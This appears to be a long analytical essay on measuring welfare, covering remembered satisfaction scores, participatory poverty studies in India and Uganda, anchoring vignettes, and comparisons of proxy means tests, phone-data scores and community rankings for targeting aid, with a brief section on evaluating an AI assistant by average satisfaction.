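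Prati and Senik have better evidence that remembered scores contain information about individuals. In the German panel of the 1980s, changes in the corrected score predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year better than changes in the raw score. Both predicted who would leave unemployment about equally well. Neither predicted whose landlord would end their tenancy, as one would expect if the tenants couldn't anticipate it. These tests show that the corrected score helps to distinguish people whose lives are improving from those whose lives are not. They can't detect an error that everyone shares, because adding the same amount to everyone's improvement leaves the differences between people unchanged. Such an error could still distort the national trend, because the trend is calculated from averages.

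The result for parents depends heavily on how much recall error is allowed for. With an assumed error of 0.12, having a child is associated with a rise of 0.20 points in the corrected score on a stretching scale, whereas the raw score falls by 0.15. With an error of 0.24, the rise is no longer statistically significant, and with an error of 0.60, parents appear to become less satisfied.

Other researchers have looked for ways to test rescaling without using memory. Harrison, in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, uses life events. If the scale has stretched, losing a job should lower people's scores by fewer points than it used to, as long as it hurts as much as before. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, a post on an online forum, looks at what dissatisfied people do. If a score of 3 now stands for a better life than it once did, people who give a 3 should be less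 likely to divorce than those who gave a 3 decades ago. The link between low scores and leaving seems to have held steady or grown stronger. This is only moderate evidence against rescaling, because divorce has also become easier and people may now leave marriages they would once have put up with.

Even perfect memories wouldn't show whether people adapted or rescaled, because both models fit the same data, as Prati and Senik concede. The raw scores are right only if nobody has rescaled, and the corrected scores are right only if nobody has adapted. Prati and Senik consider both assumptions implausibly extreme and think the truth probably lies in between. For the United States, the gain could therefore be anywhere from about half a point to 6 or even 11 points, and the low end would be smaller if the changes of survey inflated the raw trend.

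### What this means for an AI system judged by average satisfaction

Suppose a company gives everyone in a country an assistant and spends ten years tuning it to raise average satisfaction. The average is 7.0 at both the start and the end, but when people look back at the end, they rate their starting satisfaction at 6.2 on average. The shifting-scale correction subtracts a recall error of 0.12 from this 0.8-point difference, which gives a gain of 0.68 points.

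If people have rescaled, the assistant made them feel better, and a system that learned from the average would have discarded changes that helped them. If they have adapted, they feel no better, and the company should look for benefits that people get used to less easily. Easterlin thought family life and health were among these. O'Connor points out that average happiness can change permanently, and Easterlin credited full employment and welfare policies with raising it, so the company can't assume that a flat score hides a benefit.

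Rescaling can also hide harm. If Ukrainians could give the same scores during an invasion as in 2018, users could keep giving the same scores while an assistant gradually made them lonelier, because they had forgotten what a good social life was like. A company that treats a steady average as proof of safety would miss that harm.

The adaptation and rescaling models differ most in what they imply about a system that persuades people to want less. Lower aspirations make people feel better in the adaptation model, but in the rescaling model they raise the satisfaction score without changing how people feel. An AI system trained on average satisfaction would be rewarded equally in both cases.

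A randomised trial doesn't remove the problem if people judge their lives by comparison with others. Workers who receive an assistant that their colleagues lack may be more satisfied because they have got ahead of those colleagues, and that gain would disappear once everyone had an assistant. The trial would correctly measure the benefit of being among the first users but overstate the benefit of giving the assistant to everybody.

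The company could instead introduce the assistant in some towns before others and compare whole towns. Most users would then live among other users, as they would after a full launch. Comparing the improvements that people in the two groups remember would also remove much of the error caused by a shared belief in progress. No such comparison is possible for the United States since 1959. Prati and Senik recommend asking people about their present satisfaction and immediately afterwards about their satisfaction at the time of the previous survey. If people in the towns with the assistant report more improvement than people elsewhere but give the same scores, the company has evidence of a change that average scores don't show. It still won't know whether those people feel better or have only come to expect more.

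## Where poor people's own criteria and measured income disagree

A ladder score depends on what a person means by each rung. Researchers can avoid that problem by asking poor people what being poor involves, in terms anyone could check, and then finding out who still lives that way. People mention meals, shoes and school, but also things income surveys leave out, such as depending on a landlord for work and grain. By these criteria, some families have become better off while their incomes fell. Other people have described worsening hardship while measured consumption rose.

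### How people define poverty for themselves

A participatory poverty assessment is a study in which poor people, usually in groups, describe and analyse poverty where they live. Facilitators ask what separates a household that lives badly from one that lives well. They may ask the group to draw a calendar of the year's hungry months, lay out stones to show how much food people had in each decade, or sort local households by wealth, much as some aid programmes do to choose recipients. Facilitators should repeat each exercise with several groups, such as men and women, and compare the results. Appleton and Booth's *Combining Participatory and Survey-based Approaches to Poverty Monitoring and Analysis* (2001) reports that they often use only one group per village.

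The method owes much to Robert Chambers, a British scholar of rural development who argued that outsiders should let villagers do the analysis. The World Bank adopted it in the 1990s for its studies of poverty in individual countries, and around 2000 collected poor people's accounts from dozens of countries in *Voices of the Poor*. Uganda's government ran a national assessment in 1998–99 and then a second, which its Ministry of Finance, Planning and Economic Development published as *Deepening the Understanding of Poverty* (2002).

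These exercises work well within one village. Appleton and Booth report that local wealth rankings are quite robust, especially when several groups produce them. But ten stones may stand for less food in a poor village than in a richer one, so adding up the stones from a hundred villages would not give a national trend.

### Jodha's two villages

In 1978 a landlord in a village in Rajasthan, India, tried to put off paying a labourer by telling her he had no change. She untied a knot in her sari and asked whether he needed change for 50 rupees or 100. The economist N. S. Jodha tells this story in *Poverty Debate in India* (1988) because when he lived in the village in the mid-1960s, nobody there could have changed a 100-rupee note.

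Anecdotes like this led him to compare two measures of progress for 95 farm households in two villages. The first was income per person in constant prices. The average rose from 162 rupees a year in 1964–66 to 175 in 1982–84, but income fell by more than 5% in 38% of the households. He also reports that the share of households below a poverty line of 180 rupees rose from 17% to 23%. Those shares are hard to reconcile with averages below the line in both periods, so the comparison of each household with its own past is more reliable.

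The second measure came from the villagers, who talked about their progress in terms of work, debts, food and housing. The table shows some results for the 35 households whose income had fallen. A patron is a landlord or other rich villager whom poorer families relied on, and an attached labourer is a labourer tied to one.

| Share of the 35 households | 1963–66 | 1982–84 |
|---|---|---|
| With an attached or semi-attached labourer | 37% | 7% |
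| Living on a patron's land | 31% | 0% |
| Selling crops only through patrons | 86% | 23% |
| Borrowing from people other than patrons | 13% | 47% |
| With adults who skipped the third meal of the day in summer | 86% | 20% |
| Whose women and children regularly wore shoes | 0% | 86% |
| With only makeshift buildings | 91% | 34% |
| Regularly using milk or milk products | 34% | 6% |

Only milk consumption got worse, because families had begun to sell nearly all their milk. Some families that produced ten litres a day bought milk from the tea shop when they had visitors.

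Jodha took his criteria from the villagers and recorded which criteria applied to each household in each period. Unlike the retrospective comparisons Kaiser and Prati collected, his figures do not include any household's judgment of whether it was better off overall, so no one had to weigh the lost milk against freedom from a patron. He also gives the figures only for households whose income fell. If other households had gained much more, these families might have felt left behind despite their shoes and extra meals.

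### Why income fell while conditions improved

Incomes in a dry farming region vary a lot with the rain. Suppose every household's normal income rose by 8%, as the average did, but its income in each survey period varied around that level with a standard deviation of about 25%. About 36% of households would then appear to have lost more than 5%, although none had become poorer. Jodha thinks that income at one time mostly reflects temporary luck, whereas a house or a paid-off debt reflects many years. The region had a run of good rains from 1974 to 1978, and a family that built a stone room then would still have had it in a poor year. People may also judge their own poverty over a longer period. Ravallion and Lokshin found that current household income does not explain well whether people call themselves rich or poor, and they also looked at incomes at other dates, education, health and employment.

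Surveys also miss income. When researchers went back to 78 households for long interviews, they found 11% more income than a standard questionnaire had, much of the extra from casual use of common land. Ron Herring recalls a worse failure in Kanbur (2001), *Q-Squared*, a collection of short papers by poverty researchers. Interviewers for a credit survey in Pakistan failed to find some of the households and made up those households' answers from talk at the local tea shop.

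However, missing income can explain a *fall* only if the surveys missed more of it in the 1980s than in the 1960s. For income from common land, the opposite seems more likely, because all 35 households gathered wild food in the 1960s and only 20% still did in the 1980s. An error in the price index could matter more. Jodha converted incomes to constant prices on the assumption that prices had risen sixfold. If they had risen 5.4-fold for these families, average real income would have risen by 20% instead of 8%, and fewer households would have shown a loss.

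Much of what the villagers counted was consumption, such as food, shoes and better houses. Families who consume more on a lower income must be borrowing, selling things or receiving help, unless someone has measured their income wrongly. More of them were borrowing from people other than patrons, so credit may explain part of the gap between income and consumption. A consumption survey might well have matched the villagers' judgments. Jodha's results are therefore stronger evidence against using one or two years of income than against a proxy means test, which predicts consumption.

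No measure of consumption would have shown that poor families had stopped depending on patrons. Jodha reports that patrons still offered food, loans and places to live, but poor families stopped accepting because they could manage without this help. It often came with unpaid work or very high interest. A family that gives up a patron's grain and takes less certain work elsewhere might lose income and still be glad it did so. Health also improved. Piped water helped cut the number of people in the 95 households with guinea worm, a painful parasite, from 58 to 4. Someone who counts freedom and health as parts of welfare can accept both the lower incomes and the villagers' signs of progress as accurate.

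### Rising consumption and reported hardship in Uganda

In Uganda the disagreement was in the opposite direction. In household surveys, the share of people below the poverty line fell from 56% in 1992 to 35% in 1999–2000. Yet an early summary of the 1998–99 participatory assessment reported that people in every community consulted thought the poor were getting poorer and the rich richer.

The final report left this out and described the 1990s as better than the decade before. Appleton and Booth think the survey results probably influenced the change, since both teams ultimately reported to the finance ministry, which could hardly publish two contradictory findings. Anyone who read only the final report might take the participants' memories as independent support for the surveys, although the survey results had probably affected which memories the report emphasised.

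Part of the conflict arises because the two studies covered different places and periods. The assessment concentrated on poorer districts, and its participants chose their own starting points. Many compared the present with the years before Idi Amin's rule began in 1971, and in one case with 1915. In one community in Moyo, in the north, people said that food had become much more plentiful since the 1980s but was still scarcer than in the early 1970s. National income per head had only just returned to its early-1970s level, so people could truthfully describe both a recovery since 1992 and no progress since their youth.

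The claim that the poor were getting poorer is harder to reconcile with the surveys. They contradict it if it means the poor could buy less. The figures in Appleton and Booth imply that the average poor person consumed 36% less than the poverty line in 1992 and 30% less in 1999–2000, so even those who remained poor were closer to the line. The evidence is mixed if the claim means the poor were falling further behind the rich, because inequality was lower in 1997–98 than in 1992 but higher by 1999–2000.

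National averages also hide families moving in opposite directions. Lawson, McKay and Okidi used surveys that followed the same Ugandan households and found that most of those poor in 1992 were no longer poor by 1999, while many others had become poor. A group discussing its village may talk more about the families who just lost land or cattle than about those doing steadily better.

Kimberley McClean and Rosemary McGee looked for ways consumption could rise while life got worse. Families might have to buy firewood they once gathered, or pay to use a toilet in Kampala. They might sell assets to buy food, or spend more on medicine because they were ill. A man might spend the extra income on alcohol while his wife and children ate no better. Appleton and Booth treated these as hypotheses and suggested how to test most of them with data the government already had. For instance, a researcher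 could leave out spending on alcohol and health and see whether consumption still rose. Appleton and Booth found no general decline in public services, whose funding had grown substantially, but thought that fighting in parts of the country might have made life worse there. Four districts were too dangerous to include in the 1999–2000 survey.

Two of the government's own surveys suggest that the participants had noticed something real. The surveys, in 1995–96 and 1997–98, included simple questions about welfare as well as questions about consumption. Between the two, answers to the welfare questions got worse while measured poverty fell from 49% to 44%. The same conflict therefore appeared within the surveys, where differences between villages and group discussions can't explain it. The statisticians then revised the welfare questions in response to the participatory assessment, so they could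 no longer see whether the decline continued.

### Stages of Progress

The political scientist Anirudh Krishna developed a method that keeps people's own criteria but applies them more systematically. Krishna (2009), in *Who Became Poor, Who Escaped Poverty, and Why?*, describes how he and local teams used it to trace 35,567 households in 398 communities in India, Kenya, Uganda, Peru and the American state of North Carolina. It has seven steps:

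1. The team assembles a mixed group from the community, with a separate meeting for women where men would otherwise do all the talking.
2. It explains that nobody will gain or lose any benefit by taking part.
3. The group lists what a very poor household typically does first as it becomes better off, then what it does next, and so on. It also decides after which stage a household is no longer poor.
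4. The group places every household at a stage today, about ten years ago and 25 years ago, using a well-known event to fix the date.
5. The team classifies each household as having stayed poor, escaped poverty, become poor or stayed out of poverty.
6. For a random sample, the group explains what happened to each household and in what order.
7. Interviewers then visit those households and question at least two members separately.

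In Rajasthan, every village named the same first four stages out of poverty: regular food, primary school for the children, decent clothes to wear outside the house, and paying off debt in instalments. A household that had passed all four no longer counted as poor. In western Kenya, a household also had to own some cattle before it stopped counting as poor. Krishna does not use the method to compare poverty rates between countries, since the line falls in a different place in each.

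Government figures show poverty in Rajasthan falling from 46% in 1973 to 27% in 1993. But *Escaping Poverty and Becoming Poor* (Krishna, 2003) found that the net reduction in 35 villages over 25 years was quite small, because in many of them about as many households had become poor as had escaped poverty. Illness, medical bills, expensive loans and the cost of social customs usually pushed families into poverty, while new sources of income helped others escape. A formula that predicts only how many people are poor would miss most of this movement.

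Some of the difference may come from how the 2003 study defined poverty. The groups judged whether a household was poor at the time of the study by its food, clothing, debt and schooling, but they judged whether it had been poor 25 years earlier by only the first three. A family that had always managed those three but had never been able to send its children to school would therefore count as newly poor, though its situation had not changed. Adding schooling makes sense if people had come to expect more of a decent life, but it makes progress look smaller than it would by a fixed standard.

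The method depends on memory too, although people probably remember owning a cow better than how satisfied they were. Where the group and the household disagreed, the team went back until their accounts matched. In Rajasthan, they had to do this for fewer than 20 of more than 1,500 households. Such close agreement suggests that ordinary mistakes were rare, but a whole village can share a wrong story about why a family became poor, and the family may be unwilling to contradict it.

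### Whom people compare themselves with

People may compare themselves with different neighbours when they judge their own poverty. Beegle, Himelein and Ravallion (2009), in *Frame-of-Reference Bias in Subjective Welfare Regressions*, worried that this would hide real differences in welfare. They imagine three people who rate their wealth from 1 to 3. The poor one knows only people between the poorest and the middle, and the rich one knows only people between the middle and the richest. Both are near the middle of the people they know, and the third person is in the middle of the whole country, so all three could answer 2. A researcher would then conclude that wealth makes no difference to how well off people feel.

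To find out whether people use the scale so differently, the team asked them to rate the same imaginary families, a technique called anchoring vignettes. In a 2007 survey of 4,860 households in Tajikistan, people placed themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to rich. Later in the interview they placed four imaginary families, each better off than the last in land, schooling, diet, clothing and winter heating, and then placed themselves again.

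Nearly everyone put the four households in the intended order, but not on the same steps. Of the respondents, 3,276 put the poorest household on step 1, 1,352 on step 2 and 140 on step 3. These three groups rated themselves at 2.64, 2.95 and 3.12 on average, although their spending did not differ significantly. So two people with the same living standard could easily rate themselves half a step apart because one rated everybody more generously.

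Correcting for how people had rated the imaginary families had almost no effect on the estimated link between spending and self-rated welfare. The coefficient was 0.630 without the correction and 0.631 with it. Richer people gave the better-off families slightly higher ratings, although the argument about limited horizons predicts lower ones. Differences in how generously people rated made the ratings noisier but hardly changed the average relationship, because generous and strict raters were spread fairly evenly among rich and poor.

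The noise in self-ratings matters a great deal when deciding who is poor. Only 45% of households below the official poverty line put themselves on the bottom two steps of the scale, and so did 19% of the richest tenth. Reference groups can't fully explain this, since people may also count health, debts or prospects that spending doesn't capture. But Ravallion, Himelein and Beegle (2016) added surveys from Guatemala and Tanzania in *Can Subjective Questions on Economic Welfare Be Trusted?* and concluded that differences in how people use the scale cast considerable doubt on poverty rates based on self-ratings. An aid agency could still use such ratings to study which conditions are associated with feeling poor.

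Vignettes work only if people judge a stranger's household by the standard they use for their own. In Tajikistan, hearing about the four families also led a quarter of the participants to move themselves to a different step, and their new answers matched their spending slightly less well than their old ones.

A changing reference group is a more plausible explanation for Uganda than for Jodha's villages. Seeing richer people may make a woman feel poorer, but it can't change whether she skips a meal. Researchers could check for this by asking people to rate the same described family again some years later. If they place it lower than before, their standards have probably risen. This would also help to detect rescaling without relying on people's memories of how they felt.

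### What a disagreement can show

Researchers can test each explanation for a conflict between income and people's own criteria by checking what it predicts, but the conflict alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

| Possible explanation | What researchers should then find |
|---|---|
| The survey years were unusual | The gap shrinks when they average income over more years |
| The survey missed income | Long interviews with some of the households find it, and the missing share has changed over time |
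| The studies covered different people or periods | The gap shrinks when the same households answer about the same dates |
| Something other than money changed | The gap is widest where health, safety or dependence on others changed most |
| People's standards changed | People rate the same described family differently from before |

Several of these may be true at once, and the checks can still leave a disagreement about values. Suppose better surveys confirmed that a family in Rajasthan had lost 6% of its income and had stopped working for a patron. Whether the family was better off would still depend on how much it valued its freedom from the patron.

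A government that uses an AI model to choose households for aid by predicted consumption could have the same problem. If villagers say the model has passed over the poorest family, officials should first check whether it predicted that family's consumption correctly. If it did, the villagers may be counting something that consumption leaves out, such as debt to a landlord. To decide how much weight to give that, officials could ask people like those in Jodha's villages how much income they would give up to be free of a patron.

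## How neighbours' rankings compare with computed poverty scores

In aid, researchers have tried proxy means tests and neighbours' rankings in the same places, so we can directly compare an algorithm's welfare objective with people's own comparisons.

### How the scores are built

A proxy means test starts with a survey of what a sample of households consume. Statisticians use regression to estimate how much each easily observed trait adds to or subtracts from predicted consumption. Officials then record those traits for every household that might receive aid and add up the amounts to predict its consumption.

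*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) describes a test that Indonesia's government built from 49 traits, such as the type of roof, ownership of a motorbike, the number of children and the schooling of the household head. In an invented example, a formula estimates the natural logarithm of monthly consumption per person, in thousands of rupiah. It starts at 6.0, adds 0.25 for a motorbike and subtracts 0.12 for each child. A couple with a motorbike and four children score 6.0 + 0.25 − 0.48 = 5.77, or about 320,000 rupiah. A couple with one child and no motorbike score 5.88, or about 358,000 rupiah, so the programme would help the family with the motorbike first.

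Indonesia's real formulas differed by district and on average explained 48% of the variation in consumption. Two families with the same score could therefore have quite different levels of consumption. For example, if an earner falls ill, a family may consume less but keep its high score because it still has its large house.

A machine-learning score uses the same procedure with different data. For *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues surveyed 5,006 households in Bangladesh and, with their consent, matched 94% of them to phone records. They computed 1,578 statistics for each phone number, such as how often its owner added credit, how many people the owner called and which phone masts the phone connected to. They then trained an algorithm on three quarters of the households to predict consumption from these statistics, and tested it on the rest. The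 algorithm combines predictions from many decision trees, each of which sorts households by a series of yes-or-no questions about the statistics. A model like this can score anyone with a phone record, without a visit.

Both kinds of score are trained on measured consumption, so even a perfect score would measure only consumption. Developers could train a model to predict something else, but phone records may not contain enough information to do so. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for different outcomes in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. Predictions correlated with the true values at 0.20 to 0.59 for household possessions and 0.09 to 0.54 for consumption, but at only 0.04 to 0.17 for food security and 0.01 to 0.23 for mental health. The team had only one survey from each country, so it could not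 check whether a person's scores would change when their life did.

### Ranking households on a string

In 2008 and 2009, Alatas and colleagues worked with Indonesia's government to compare three ways of choosing who would receive a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, or about $3. They randomly divided 640 subvillages, with about 54 households each, among these methods:

- **Formula:** officials visited every household, and those with the lowest scores received the money.
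- **Community ranking:** residents ranked all the households at a meeting, and the poorest received the money.
- **Hybrid:** residents ranked everyone, then officials visited the households at the bottom and used the formula to choose among them.

At the meetings, a facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best off. The facilitator held up cards naming two households and asked, "Which of these two households is better off?" Residents then placed each new card by comparing the household with others already on the string. They knew that the lowest-ranked households would be paid, but not how many.

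Before anyone mentioned the payment, interviewers measured the consumption of about nine households in each subvillage. They also asked people to rank the other surveyed households in private, and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest.

Judged by consumption, the formula wrongly included or excluded 30% of households and the other two methods about 33%, a difference that was only marginally significant. Most of the extra mistakes involved people near the poverty line, and the community ranking identified the very poor about as well as the formula did. In a simulation of a larger programme paying 100,000 rupiah a month, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with the community ranking.

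The results differed when the researchers compared each method's ranking with other standards. The table shows the average rank correlation within a subvillage, where 1 means that the two rankings are in the same order.

| Standard | Formula | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Subvillage head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
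| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The 0.75 is less impressive than it looks because both sides of the comparison are neighbours' opinions. Households' ratings of themselves are a more independent check, and people gave them before they had any reason to exaggerate to get this payment. Differences in reference groups also matter less here than in a national survey, since people in one subvillage have many of the same neighbours to compare themselves with.

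Residents were also happier with the community ranking. Comment boxes in the formula villages contained 1.7 complaints on average, compared with 0.6 in the community villages. In the formula villages, 57% of people thought the list left out a poor household, compared with 38% in the community villages. The hybrid method barely improved residents' satisfaction, and Alatas and colleagues see no reason to use it.

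People may accept a list because their own community made it, so fewer complaints don't prove that it is more accurate. People were about as satisfied when a handful of local leaders held the meeting as when everyone could come, so taking part doesn't explain the higher satisfaction. By contrast, Aiken and colleagues report an experiment in Niger in which people were more likely to see the formula as legitimate.

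### Worse by one standard, better by another

Neighbours' rankings can be worse than a formula at finding people who consume little and still be better at finding people who are badly off. Suppose that welfare, as villagers see it, is the sum of consumption and security, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose also that neighbours judge this sum with a random error of the same variance as each component. Their judgments would then correlate at 1/√3 = 0.58 with consumption and at √(2/3) = 0.82 with welfare. A formula that explains 48% of the variation in consumption would correlate with it at √0.48 = 0.69. If the formula's score contains no information about security, it would correlate with welfare at only 0.69/√2 = 0.49.

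Something like this seems to have happened in Indonesia. At the same consumption per person, neighbours privately ranked widows about 10 percentile points poorer than other people, and families with ties to local leaders about 9 points richer. A widow with no well-placed relatives may eat as well as her neighbours this month but be in far more trouble if she falls ill. Neighbours also ranked large families as better off than small ones with the same consumption per person, perhaps because people who live together can share a kitchen and a roof.

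Among households with the same formula score, neighbours tended to rank those that consumed more as richer, so they knew something about consumption that the formula didn't capture. Alatas and colleagues therefore think that most of the gap comes from a different idea of poverty rather than from bad guesses about consumption. They concede that the evidence on schooling is ambiguous. Neighbours ranked poorly educated people as poorer than their consumption implied, which could mean that they cared about earning power or that they relied too much on a visible sign of poverty.

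Widows, however, did not place themselves significantly lower on the ladder than other people with the same level of consumption placed themselves. Neighbours may overestimate how hard widowhood is, or widows may have come to expect less, as Sen argued about widows in India. An aid agency that treated neighbours' rankings as the truth would be assuming the second explanation.

Tiredness may have made some rankings worse. Meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and the researchers randomised the order in which households were ranked. The estimated error rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for the first household ranked than for the last, though chance could explain the difference. Early in the meetings, the community did slightly better than the formula even when judged by consumption. Shorter meetings, or several groups that each rank part of the village, might therefore remove some of the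 formula's advantage.

### Turning comparisons into a scale

The cards on the string give an order but not distances, and they hide how much people disagreed. The Bradley–Terry model uses many separate answers to place households on a scale. It gives each household a strength s, and the odds that people judge A poorer than B equal the ratio of their strengths:

odds(A poorer than B) = s_A / s_B

Suppose people judge A poorer than B by odds of 3 to 1, and B poorer than C by 1.5 to 1. If C's strength is 1, then B's is 1.5 and A's is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The odds that people judge A poorer than C are therefore 4.5 to 1, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%, and nobody had to compare the two directly. In practice, answers are never this consistent, so researchers look for the strengths that make the full set of answers most probable.

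The model can also fail in a way that researchers can detect. If people who do compare A with C pick A only 60% of the time, a single scale can't describe their judgments. They may be thinking of debts when they compare A with B and of land when they compare A with C.

Distances on the scale measure how reliably people tell households apart, not how far apart their living standards are. If everyone can see that A is slightly poorer than B, the odds that a neighbour ranks A as poorer may be 50 to 1, even though the difference is worth only a few dollars. It would therefore be a mistake to pay A fifty times as much aid as B, or to expect these distances to match differences in predicted consumption.

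### Neighbourhoods in Dar es Salaam

In *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley-Terry Model*, Seymour, Sirl and colleagues (2020) used this approach to map poverty in Tanzania's largest city, where official statistics were out of date. In August 2018, 224 residents made 75,078 comparisons among the city's 452 subwards, its smallest administrative areas. Residents first marked the parts of the city they knew. For each pair of subwards, they said which was more affluent, called the two about equal, or said they didn't know one of them.

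The standard model needs a lot of data. If an area loses every comparison, for example, the data put no limit on how poor it might be. Seymour and colleagues therefore assumed that adjoining areas tend to be similar, so answers about one area also inform the estimates for those next to it. With this assumption, the 13,361 comparisons from the first two days gave scores that correlated at 0.83 with those from the full two weeks. The full data included the first two days, so the two sets of scores were not independent. The result shows that fewer answers would have given much the same map, but it does not show that the map was right.

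About 15% of the comparisons were ties, but the results hardly depended on how the researchers treated them. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024), which uses models that allow ties to study abuse in two British counties, notes that judges in earlier studies got tired and struggled to compare similar areas. If people can answer "about equal", they don't have to guess.

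Men and women mostly agreed on which parts of Dar es Salaam were poorer, but women saw some central areas as poorer than men did. The difference was considerable in Hananasif, near the business district. Seymour and colleagues suggest that women may feel less safe in the centre, or that its jobs and nightlife offer more to men. Averaging all the judges' comparisons would partly hide this difference, especially because men made 72% of them. The estimates were least certain for poorer areas, because fewer judges knew them.

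Residents' scores can be used to check maps computed from other data. Carrington, Dryden and colleagues (2024), in *Urban mapping in Dar es Salaam using AJIVE*, combined satellite images with phone records from 593 masts and compared the estimates with the residents' scores. They concluded that the images and records could identify deprived areas. But the phone records dated from 2014, four years before the residents' comparisons, and the city was growing fast, so a disagreement between the estimates and the scores may only mean that the neighbourhood had changed.

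### Scores from phone records

Togo used phone data and machine learning to help choose recipients for Novissi, an emergency cash programme during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this substantially outperformed choosing people by where they lived. The advantage was small in the national survey data that Aiken and colleagues later reanalysed. Choosing by phone score there identified 50% of the poorest 29% of households, compared with 48% for choosing the poorest cantons (small districts) and 63% for a proxy means test.

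In Afghanistan, researchers tested whether phone data could identify the families eligible for a programme for the "ultra-poor". *Poverty Mapping* reports an accuracy of 0.68 for the phone data, compared with 0.73 for a measure of possessions and 0.71 for measured consumption. Accuracy here is the chance that a method ranks a random eligible family as poorer than a random ineligible one, so guessing would score 0.5. Consumption did only slightly better than the phone data, which suggests that the programme's definition of ultra-poverty involved more than low consumption.

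The first direct comparison of a phone score, a proxy means test and a community ranking came from southern Bangladesh, where the charity GiveDirectly was giving about $300 each to 22,000 households. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, Aiken and colleagues brought together 12 to 25 residents to pick out the poorest fifth of households, who received a separate payment of about $9. A survey asked people privately to rate the living standards of eight other households and to rank them. The table shows how well each method identified people with low consumption.

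| Method | Rank correlation with consumption | Share of the poorest 21% found |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.65 | 52% |
| Household's rating of itself | 0.40 | 30% |
| Phone score | 0.23 | 32% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 0.23 | 28% |
| Community meeting | 0.15 | 26% |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.03 | 22% |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 21% |

The community meeting did barely better than chance. A different idea of poverty explains this result less well than it did in Indonesia. The meeting's task was to find people of low "socio-economic status", which isn't the same as low consumption, and it favoured widows, as the Indonesian villages did. But when the researchers compared the methods with households' ratings of their own wealth, the proxy means test still beat the meeting, which did about as well as the phone score.

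The proxy means test had some advantages that one in actual use would lack. Aiken and colleagues trained it on a fresh survey of the same area, chose the best of several statistical methods, and let it use traits that people could easily misreport. They regard it as a best case. The phone score was at a disadvantage because they put households without usable phone data last in line. Ranking is also hard for any method in a small region where most people are poor, because there are fewer large differences between households.

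In their private answers, neighbours' ratings contained some information about consumption, while their rankings of the same households contained almost none. This is evidence against the view that comparing is always easier than rating. One possible reason is that a rank among eight neighbours can't show that all eight are poor. Using only the ratings from neighbours who were confident in their answers raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.32, so an agency that collects such judgments should ask people how sure they are.

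Cost can still favour the phone score. Visiting a household for the proxy means test cost about $1.25 in Bangladesh and typically costs $4 elsewhere, whereas scoring one more phone costs almost nothing. To weigh accuracy against money left for aid, Aiken and colleagues gave a household that consumes c the utility

U = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ), with σ = 3

which makes an extra dollar count eight times as much for a family that consumes half as much. By this measure the proxy means test achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect targeting in Bangladesh, the phone score 45.1% and the community meeting 38.8%. In Togo, where visits cost more and the data left out people without phones, the phone score came out slightly ahead of the proxy means test, at 68.1% to 65.7%.

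This calculation is useful to a government that has already decided to help people with low consumption. It can't test whether consumption is the right objective, because U depends only on consumption. If a village passes over a couple to help a widow who consumes slightly more, the calculation always counts that as a loss. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) has a similar limitation, which it acknowledges. It checks whether maps built from phone and satellite data find the areas that a reference ranking puts at the bottom, but does not measure whether aid sent there improves anyone's welfare.

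### What neighbours know and what they will say

Trachtman notes in *Are our neighbors really that nosy?* that researchers often assume everyone in a small village knows when a family has a bad harvest or an earner falls ill. A formula based on roofs and motorbikes tends to miss such temporary setbacks, so neighbours' knowledge of them is one of the main arguments for community rankings.

*How much do our neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2026) tested this argument in Central Java. Participants ranked other members of their community on measures of welfare that differ in how strongly they respond to temporary setbacks. According to FKP's (2022) seminar announcement, 300 families took part and the measures were consumption, neediness and assets. The researchers found little evidence that neighbours' information reflects temporary setbacks better. Neighbours may therefore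 be no better than the formula at identifying a family whose earner has just fallen ill.

Neighbours do notice some setbacks. *Community Targeting at Scale*, by Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, found that Indonesian villages gave extra weight to recent illness when choosing who would receive aid. People may also know more about a place than about the families in it. For *Towards Modeling Road Access Deprivation in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025), residents of Nairobi, Lagos and Kano judged how poor road access was in small squares on a map. When they disagreed about a square, they usually chose adjacent levels, such as low and medium, though roads are easier to observe than a neighbour's debts.

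Local leaders might steer a ranking towards their friends. To check for this, Alatas and colleagues opened half of the meetings to everyone and limited the rest to at most seven people whom the subvillage head had invited. Error rates were the same in both kinds of meeting. Families with ties to leaders were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money under the community ranking than under the formula. Reviewing other evidence, Trachtman reports that leaders' influence distorted results relatively little in Indonesia, and that their influence in Malawi didn't reduce accuracy.

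With only $3 at stake, people had little reason to cheat. Sumarto and colleagues therefore examined a programme worth almost $1,000 to each family over six years, in which the government randomly assigned villages to a formula or a community meeting. The meetings still favoured poorer households and matched people's judgments of each other better than the formula did. But these meetings started from a list produced by the formula, so they had fewer opportunities for error than those in the $3 experiment. In 2020, village governments chose over 8 million households for pandemic aid through meetings without outside facilitators. A household that consumed twice as much as another had 38% lower odds of receiving the aid.

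People can also answer strategically without help from leaders. In Bangladesh, households' ratings of themselves tracked consumption better than their neighbours' ratings did, but nobody stood to gain from the answers. Aiken and colleagues doubt that such ratings would stay accurate in a real programme. A ranking with a fixed number of places makes lying harder, since moving a friend onto the list pushes someone else off, and that person's relatives may be in the room. Families can also manipulate their computed scores by hiding a motorbike or changing how they use their phones.

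### Comparing people in different villages

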